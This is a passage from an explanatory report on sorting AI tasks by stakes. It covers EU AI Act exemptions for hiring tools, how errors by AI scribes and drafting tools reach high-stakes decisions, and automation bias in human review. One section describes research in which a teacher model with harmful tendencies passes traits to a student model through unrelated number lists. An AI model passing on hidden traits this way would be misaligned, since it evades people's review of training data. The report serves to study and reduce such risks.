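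Fixed fields would make the tool legally safer but could make it less useful. An applicant who learned bookkeeping by running a family shop may have nothing to put under "degrees" or "licences". A free-text summary could mention the shop, but it could also leave it out, and the recruiter wouldn't know about the omission without opening the application.

### The profiling exception

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work.

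The Commission illustrates the exception with software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The software can be exempt if it uses anonymised records of completed decisions, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The exception therefore protects anyone the system evaluates, not only the applicants.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) concludes that the exception removes "a substantial proportion" of human resources tools from the exemption, since most recruitment tools evaluate individuals. That is right for tools that score or rank people. It is less certain for a summariser, because using personal data isn't enough to trigger the exception. The tool must also evaluate people, which the Commission says always includes some prediction, assessment or judgement.

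A language model summarising a CV could write "Worked as a nurse from 2014 to 2022", which is a fact, or "Experienced nurse with an unexplained career gap", which contains two judgements. The legal classification depends on the system's purpose, so an occasional judgement probably wouldn't turn a summariser into a profiling system. But a vendor that wants the exemption would be wise to test how often its tool makes such judgements, especially if it advertises "insights" into candidates.

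### General-purpose assistants

A recruiter can summarise applications by pasting them into a general-purpose chatbot. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose, as the status of medical software does.

If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The MHRA applies a similar rule to disclaimers for medical scribes.

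An employer may also take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose a firm buys an assistant whose maker clearly excludes hiring, then sets it up to rank applicants. The firm may now have to do the risk management and documentation normally expected of a software company. A human resources manager could easily cause the firm to take on these duties without realising it, because the firm approved the assistant months ago for writing emails.

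Splitting a tool into parts doesn't avoid the rules. If a summariser passes its paragraphs to a second program that ranks candidates, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural part keeps its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case.

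### Who decides, and who can check

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption and doesn't need prior approval. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment explaining what the system is for, why it would normally be high-risk, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to any authority that asks for it.

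Providers classify their own systems, but this leaves more of a record than the British rules for scribes, under which the maker of an exempt product doesn't register it as a device. The Commission encourages employers to look up a tool in the database before they buy it. Authorities can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

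These checks depend on inspection, but an authority with a few inspectors can't read every assessment, and a well-written assessment may not show how the tool behaves. Inspectors can use the database to see which tools rely on the exemption. They can't use it to find a vendor that never realised its product has a listed use, because that vendor has no reason to register.

Some providers may have wrongly concluded that their products aren't high-risk. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, warns companies to reconsider if they reached that conclusion because their software only ranks or filters material and a person makes the choice. Under the draft, a tool that ranks applicants isn't exempt, regardless of who makes the final choice. Secure Privacy benefits when companies worry about compliance, and its warning doesn't show how many have made this mistake.

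### What changed in 2026

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft for comment on 19 May. The guidelines are still not final, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But McCann FitzGerald considers them the best available indication of how regulators will classify systems.

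In July the EU also amended the AI Act itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

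The amendment keeps the duties to document an exemption and register the system, but removes two items from the registration form. The European Union says this makes the burden more proportionate for systems that aren't high-risk, though it also calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. A shorter form is reasonable for an interview scheduler, but for a borderline tool such as the summariser, it gives an employer or journalist less information.

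The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years without claiming any exemption, as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. That may be difficult for a product built on language models that are replaced every few months.

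Because of the delay, nobody knows yet how many providers will claim the exemptions or how often authorities will disagree.

### Why exempt supporting work at all

The best argument for the exemptions in Article 6(3) is that without them, the high-risk category would cover routine administrative software. The Commission reads "recruitment" broadly, from the search for candidates to the signing of a contract. Its examples of hiring systems that qualify for an exemption include software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, or emails applicants to confirm that their application has arrived. Without the exemptions, each of these would require a risk management system.

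That would waste money and inspectors' time. It would probably also make the high-risk label less useful, because employers would learn that most "high-risk" tools are harmless and might take the label less seriously when it mattered.

Other laws can still apply to AI that is exempt from the high-risk rules. A summariser, for example, can still be subject to data protection law and the ban on discrimination in hiring.

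The objection is that preparing a decision can amount to making it. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads every summary but opens only 40 full applications. The other 360 applicants are judged on their summaries alone. If the tool leaves a required licence out of a summary, the applicant is probably rejected, and neither side learns of the omission. The error can go uncorrected indefinitely, so the task isn't low-stakes in Christiano's sense, even though each summary is only a paragraph.

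The Commission partly accepts this. It says that analysis that influences access to later stages "operates de facto as filtering". It classifies a background-checking tool as high-risk partly because recruiters may exclude flagged candidates before anyone reads their files. Studies of how people use such outputs are relevant to how often this happens and to low-stakes tasks in general.

A summary's influence depends on the recruiter as much as on the tool. A recruiter with 12 applicants may read every application and use the summaries as an index, while for a recruiter with 400, the same software largely determines which applicants are considered. But the provider has to classify the software before either recruiter buys it. The provider could state that recruiters must always read the full application, but an overworked recruiter will ignore that instruction, and the provider may never find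 out.

### How much influence is too much

Legislators can also set the threshold higher. In the United States, federal memorandum M-25-21 uses a "principal basis" test to identify high-impact AI in government agencies. In ordinary English, a principal basis is a main reason for a decision, which is more than a material influence on it. Under such a test, agencies could use many more tools without extra safeguards, including some that regularly change the outcome.

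Suppose an agency hires by weighting the interview at 50%, a written test at 30% and an AI summary at 20%. The summary isn't the principal basis for the final choice, but it could easily determine which of two close candidates is hired. It would probably count as a material influence under the EU's wording.

Whether AI only assists a decision can depend on which decision the agency examines. When a recruiter uses AI summaries to cut 400 applicants to 40, the summaries are the principal basis for 360 rejections, even if they carry little weight in the choice among the remaining 40. An agency that considers only the final appointment would miss this. Any test of influence, including those in Colorado's AI law and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, therefore needs a rule about which decision to examine. The first cut usually matters most to applicants because it eliminates most of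 them.

A test of influence must also account for how people actually work, and evidence of this is hard to get. Article 6 allows the Commission to add exemptions and requires it to delete one if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection. But the Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems don't apply to exempt ones. If a summariser regularly drops qualifications from applications, its provider may have no log of this, and the applicants who could complain don't know there was a summary.

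## How errors in low-stakes tasks reach high-stakes decisions

An error in a low-stakes task can do serious harm if someone later relies on the result for something more important. Such errors can spread in at least four ways: through records people consult later, software that selects which cases a person sees, components that two systems share, and data that developers use to train new models.

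### One missing allergy, step by step

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and an AI scribe leaves it out of the visit summary. Nothing happens to the patient that day. Harm requires three more steps: the doctor signs the summary without noticing, a later prescriber relies on it and gives penicillin, and the patient has a serious reaction. The chance of harm is the product of the four chances, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

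P(harm) = P(omitted) × P(missed) × P(relied on) × P(reaction)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Middle guess | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe omits the allergy | 1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| The doctor misses the omission | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| A later prescriber relies on the record and gives penicillin | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| The patient has a serious reaction | 10% | 3% | 30% |
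| **Patients harmed per million such summaries** | **30** | **0.4** | **1,620** |

If a serious reaction costs $100,000, the middle column gives an expected loss of $3 per summary. An official who counts only the $5 it takes to correct a faulty note would estimate 5 cents per summary, one-sixtieth of that amount.

If ten later prescribers face the same situation and nobody corrects the record, the middle estimate rises from 30 harmed patients per million to about 290. But doctors also leave allergies out of their own notes. If they would have omitted 0.8% of them, and missed those omissions as often as they miss the scribe's, then with one prescriber the scribe adds only 6 harmed patients per million.

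Participants in the MHRA workshop on language models said that an error about an allergy carries a different risk from other summarising errors. A single score for "summarising" does not show this difference.

The optimistic and pessimistic totals differ by a factor of 4,500, although no individual guess is absurd. Better data would narrow the range, but researchers have mostly studied the first two steps.

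### How often scribes get notes wrong

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models from different companies tried to refute the more important ones. The 618 findings that survived this check appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

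The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

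The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers told the same reviewing model to be lenient rather than strict about accepting possible errors, it confirmed 79% of a sample instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two doctors, checking separate samples, upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 errors that the strict review had confirmed. But they also upheld all 13 they saw that it had rejected, so either the strict standard misses many real errors or doctors tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

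The scribes also had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might supply names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

Doctors who rated AI scribes' drafts from real consultations found errors at a broadly similar rate, but considered few of them dangerous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors at the University of California, Davis rate 356 drafts from their own visits in 2024. The doctors found omissions in 18% of drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers working partly from memory, so they may have overlooked some omissions.

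The same project shows how some errors could get into the record. Of 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those as in the rated drafts, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have kept a serious error and received no edits. The real number of notes that kept a serious error could be lower, because doctors have less reason to edit good drafts, or higher, because a doctor may fix a typing error and miss the wrong dose in the next line.

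In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British GPs who used scribes reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. But GPs can only report the errors they notice, and the chain above begins with an error the doctor misses.

Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes. Accuracy made up 4% of the maximum score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. The province set no minimum score for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved.

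The province had tested the scribes on two simulated consultations. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Suppliers generated the notes themselves, without a live demonstration, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

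Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), replied that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The age of the tests is a good reason not to treat Ontario's figures as current, but Fox and colleagues tested products from the summer of 2026 and still found wrong drugs and doses. Falk's second point also means that patient safety depends on the doctor's review, the second step in the chain.

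A fair assessment of AI scribes also has to count the errors people make. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison in which scribes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, though these ratings don't show how many errors were dangerous. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe supplier's own comparison, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. The 11-point difference matters more than the 31% when deciding whether to allow scribes.

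### What happens after the doctor signs

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that clinicians copy signed notes into later ones and summarise them in referrals, and that billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools draw on them. If an AI scribe omits a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the signed note to later orders and care.

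*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured one similar link, in which an interpreter makes the error before the scribe writes its note. Two scribes were tested on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting errors. One repeated 11 of the errors in its notes, and the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. For the clinician's words, they repeated only three and two. The experiment was small, but it shows that a scribe can accurately record a conversation and still pass on a mistake.

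Later steps offer several chances to catch an error, but omissions are hard to see because nothing in the note shows that anything is missing. An automated check may not help much. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models that check scribe notes perform near chance at spotting omissions.

Patients sometimes notice errors that doctors and software miss. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the watchdog Healthwatch began its research after patients reported errors in their records. The Next Web describes one case in which a summary left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient who remembers the consultation could notice that omission, but only if they see the summary.

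Errors in notes don't lead directly to injuries, partly because a pharmacist or another doctor can ask about allergies again before giving a drug. This kind of check works less well when the record contains a plausible instruction. In a presentation published by the National Academies, a clinician described deciding to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

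*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a study of consequences, as it measured doctors' decisions. It compared 20,302 annual check-ups in Massachusetts that used an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe. Notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but 14% of those visits led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral, compared with 17% of visits in the same period without a scribe. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of any of these outcomes were 17% lower with an AI scribe.

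This doesn't prove that scribes changed the decisions. Clinics adopted scribes unevenly, and the doctors who used them may have treated depression differently anyway. Fewer interventions could mean missed illness or less unnecessary treatment. There is strong evidence that AI notes contain errors and reasonable evidence that some errors survive review, but none of these researchers measured how many patients the errors injured.

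### Drafting a reply can change the advice

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor edits and sends the reply, so an organisation could easily classify the task as routine writing.

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer doctors answer 100 invented patient questions, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgently the patient needed help.

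The edited replies averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 34 for the answers the doctors wrote alone. Their content was also closer to the drafts, which gave more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own answers but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. The doctors had adopted some of GPT-4's medical judgement as well as its wording.

The doctors also agreed with each other more when they used the drafts. Agreement on content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is an improvement if the draft is right, but several doctors may make the same mistake if it is wrong.

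Biro and colleagues tested review more directly in 2025 by planting errors in four of the drafts they gave to 20 primary care doctors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor "sent" at least one reply containing an error. The 60% chance of a missed omission in the allergy example is invented, but the doctors' average miss rate suggests that it is plausible.

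Both experiments were simulations, so no patient received the bad advice. Real doctors may also use drafts less than the participants had to. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of their drafts. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. Low use limits both the harm and the time saved, so hospitals have a reason to encourage doctors to rely on drafts more.

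### Police reports about minor incidents

Police reports can also become more important later. In 2024 Axon, which makes police body cameras, released Draft One, a tool that writes a first draft of a report from the camera's audio. The Associated Press reported in August that year that Oklahoma City police used it only for minor incidents without an arrest, after prosecutors had advised caution. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, could use it for any case.

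Starting to use AI on reports of minor incidents is sensible because most of them never reach a court, but officers can judge only how serious an incident looks when they write the report. Suppose two neighbours argue about a fence and the AI draft attributes a threat to the wrong one. Six months later one of them is in hospital, and a detective reads the old report to find out who had been threatening whom. The report now matters in an assault case, but it received only the checks used for minor incidents.

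The officer has the first chance to catch the error, by comparing the draft with their own memory. The video allows a better check later, if the force still has it. Many forces delete footage of minor incidents sooner than footage of serious crimes, so the low rating can also remove the evidence that would expose the mistake.

Knowing which words came from the AI also helps. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Draft One for not keeping its original drafts. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose AI use in reports and keep the first draft. Defence lawyers can compare that draft with the final version, but they still need the recording to find an error that appears in both.

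The evidence on how often false statements in AI-drafted police reports reach court is weak. A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that AI assistance didn't make officers write reports faster, but writing speed doesn't show whether false statements reach court. Obvious errors also reveal little about the risk. In Heber City, Utah, a draft picked up a Disney film playing in the background and stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Any officer would delete that sentence, but could miss a threat attributed to the wrong neighbour because it looks normal.

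### Software that decides which cases a person sees

When software selects cases for attention, a reviewer may never see the cases it leaves out. A well-known example is an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a 2019 paper in *Science*. American health systems used it to find patients who might benefit from a programme of extra care. It ranked patients by risk and identified those at highest risk for the programme, while doctors considered some of the others.

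The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically identified for the programme, and that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

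The error began when someone chose to have the software predict cost, and it reached the doctors through the ranked list. A test of how well the software predicted cost would have missed it. Finding it required comparing the scores with the health of all the patients, including those the software hadn't selected. The researchers could do this because they had the records of nearly 50,000 people.

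This is strong evidence that a real system misdirected care. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who was sick and who was selected for the programme, but they did not measure how many people became sicker because they missed out on it.

A selection tool does less damage if people also see the cases it misses. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, but doctors and nurses were still treating those patients and could recognise the illness without an alert.

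*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes growing interest in software that flags emergencies in patients' messages at clinics without enough staff to sort them. Medical assistants or care coordinators now usually read the messages before sending them to a doctor. If a clinic replaces that first reading with software, an emergency the software fails to flag may wait until someone reaches it in the queue.

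Such errors are hard to find. In an invented example, a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. The software flags 500 messages, including 90 of the urgent ones. Doctors who read the flagged messages will see plenty of false alarms, but they won't see the ten urgent messages among the 9,500 left unflagged. If someone reads 300 of those 9,500 at random, the chance of finding even one urgent message is only about 27%. The clinic would do better to sample messages the software considered borderline, or to check whether patients who later went to hospital had written beforehand.

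### An insulin pump's phone app

A harmless-looking component can also disable a more important one without giving anyone wrong information. An example that didn't involve AI is the version of an iPhone app for insulin pumps that Tandem Diabetes Care recalled in 2024.

According to the FDA's recall notice, a software fault made the app crash, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it. This cycle could repeat, and the resulting Bluetooth communication between phone and pump drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than its user expected and stop delivering insulin. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop a life-threatening condition within hours.

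The app could request doses as well as display data, so a careful assessor wouldn't have put it in the bottom tier. But an app that only displayed blood glucose could have drained the battery in the same way, even if every number on its screen was right. Assessors using IMDRF's grid for medical software would miss this problem, because they rate each module by the information it provides.

Tandem could have caught the fault by running the app and pump together for long periods and measuring battery use after repeated crashes. Limiting how often the app could contact the pump would also have contained the fault. The pump's low-battery warning was the last protection, and a sleeping user could miss it.

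By mid-April 2024, there were reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. This is the most direct evidence of harm for any of the four routes, because the technical cause is known and people reported injuries. But the reports don't show the rate of injury, and one recall can't show how common such failures are.

A fault in a low-stakes AI tool can stop a high-stakes one if the two share resources. Suppose a hospital runs a meeting summariser and a tool for reading urgent scans on the same cloud account. If the summariser gets stuck in a loop and uses up the account's quota, the scan reader stops too. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the meeting summaries would have no reason to expect this.

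### Traits that pass through training data

The last route starts when developers train one AI model on text written by another. An organisation might use a model to produce thousands of training examples, a task that looks safe because each example is harmless. If the organisation then uses those examples to train a second model for more sensitive work, the second model may pick up some of the first model's traits.

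In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than before training. In another test, a student trained on number lists from a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions.

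A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the content of the data may not matter. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters, the internal numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that the teacher's have shifted by a small amount *d*. If the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to small parameter changes, the teacher's output on some input has changed by about *Jd*. One small training step to imitate that output moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own shift is

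*d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student either moves partly towards the teacher or doesn't move at all, whatever the input was about. If the two models start with different parameters, they have different matrices and the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many.

Experiments have mostly found that a common origin matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) states that the effect appears most consistently when both models derive from the same one, but that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a broad range of topics. Some of that transfer may come from subtle traces of the teacher's preference in the training answers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe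 later work showing that people and AI models could often identify such traces in one of these sets of ordinary-looking answers.

Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable parameters to a model instead of changing all the existing ones. They found that transfer peaked when the added set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

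Feng and colleagues corrected that result by choosing the best learning rate, roughly the size of each training step, for every setting. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition, but only 3% of the time when the whole model was trained. Training the whole model could also transfer the preference, but only with far more data. Other methods that limit how much a model changes also strengthened the effect, even though developers often use them to prevent unwanted side effects.

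Whether a student model shows a trait picked up from its teacher can also depend on the student's instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with the same introductory instruction in every example. When they kept that instruction during testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When they left it out, the student did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A safety test that doesn't use the training instruction could therefore miss a trait that appears in actual use.

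*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, and again shows stronger transfer with more training data. There is now good evidence, at least under laboratory conditions, that traits can pass through unrelated data. But these experiments measured preferences and answers to test questions, not harm to users of deployed products.

People can't catch the problem by reading the number lists. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model produced their training data and, if they doubt that model's behaviour, not using its data to train a student with the same origin. They also need to test the finished student under realistic instructions. Feng and colleagues recommend including everyday requests, such as one for a short story, because some students don't show their new preference when asked directly but mention the animal in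 the story.

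## Whether human review works in the tiers that require it

In most schemes, the extra safeguard for a high-stakes task is a person who checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Sorting tasks by stakes should make that person's job easier. A reviewer with eight hours to check 240 outputs has two minutes for each. If only the high-stakes outputs need review, and they make up 12% of the total, as in Shao and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations, the reviewer has 29 to check and more than 16 minutes for each.

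Reviewers should also pay closer attention when they get fewer requests, since people stop reading warnings that rarely matter. But sorting by stakes doesn't make errors more common among the outputs they review. If the AI gets 99 in 100 of those right, the reviewer still sees 99 good outputs for every bad one, even when the stakes are high.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals had this problem long before generative AI. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns of harmful combinations. In many hospitals, the software shows so many warnings that doctors override most of them.

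Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, studied the logs of 71,350 alerts from 2004 and 2005 at two American teaching hospitals that used the same checking service. The first hospital displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the second did not. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

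The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because for the most severe alerts, the hospital that sorted its alerts also used "hard stops", which block the order until the doctor changes it. Better evidence comes from the moderately severe alerts, which doctors accepted 29% of the time at the sorting hospital and 10% at the other. But doctors were not randomly assigned to a display, and the two hospitals may have differed in their patients, staff or habits.

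Accepting an alert isn't always right either. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, a study of patients taking several drugs, found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert didn't matter for that patient. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that doctors aren't paying attention. If a hospital raises its acceptance rate, its doctors may be making some unnecessary changes to treatment.

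Clinicians also don't reliably pay more attention to more severe alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than less severe ones. Paterno and colleagues' results support sorting alerts by severity, but they more strongly support blocking the most dangerous orders.

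### Mammograms sorted by risk

The best evidence that concentrating review can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to the usual two readers or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

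The program also marked suspicious spots on the images. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were supposed to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously wrong. They clearly felt free to disagree with the AI, since they called back only 38.9% of these women.

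The final results also cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The radiologists missed some of these cancers.

| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
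| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI support isn't much worse on this measure, but the apparent improvement could be chance.

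MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting. Sorting saved labour, but taking away the second reader can hardly help the first one find more cancers, so most of the extra detection probably came from the AI's marks and scores. Sixteen radiologists, nearly all experienced, did the readings with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says the trial didn't evaluate long-term outcomes or whether the method is worth its cost. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt it.

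*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of past mammograms, suggests how many cancers MASAI's rule would leave to a single reader. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had one reader. A newer version did better on the cancers found at screening but no better on interval cancers. Some interval cancers may have been too small to see at screening, so a second reader wouldn't necessarily have found them.

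MASAI sorted cases by measured risk, whereas most AI policies sort tasks by assumed stakes. The trial varied *p* in the formula for how deep a check should go, *C*′(*s*) = *pL*. *L* was roughly constant because a missed cancer is serious for any woman. Radiologists could see from the risk score where a problem was likely, and the researchers could check the score against later diagnoses. A reviewer can learn from a stakes-based tier that an error would be serious, but not which outputs are likely to contain one.

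In MASAI's lower tier, a radiologist also read every woman's mammogram, while many workplace schemes give their lower tiers a quick check or no review. The trial supports adding a second expert where problems are likely. An organisation could do the same within its top tier if it had a score that predicted the AI's errors, but it would have to test that score first.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

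A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may no longer judge the case independently. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found clear automation bias. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

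The same thing happens with language models. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

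That trial compares flawed advice with sound advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice from an AI greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its level without AI. The participants in all of these experiments knew that no patient was at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

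This effect can greatly reduce the value of a review. For example, an AI might produce 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If a reviewer gets 80% of such cases right when working alone, a manager might expect 10 errors to get through. But if the reviewer catches only 46% of the errors after seeing the AI's answers, and wrongly changes 2% of the good outputs, 27 errors get through and the reviewer adds 19 new ones. The total falls only from 50 to 46. These figures are invented, but the drop from 80% to 46% is about as large as the experiments suggest.

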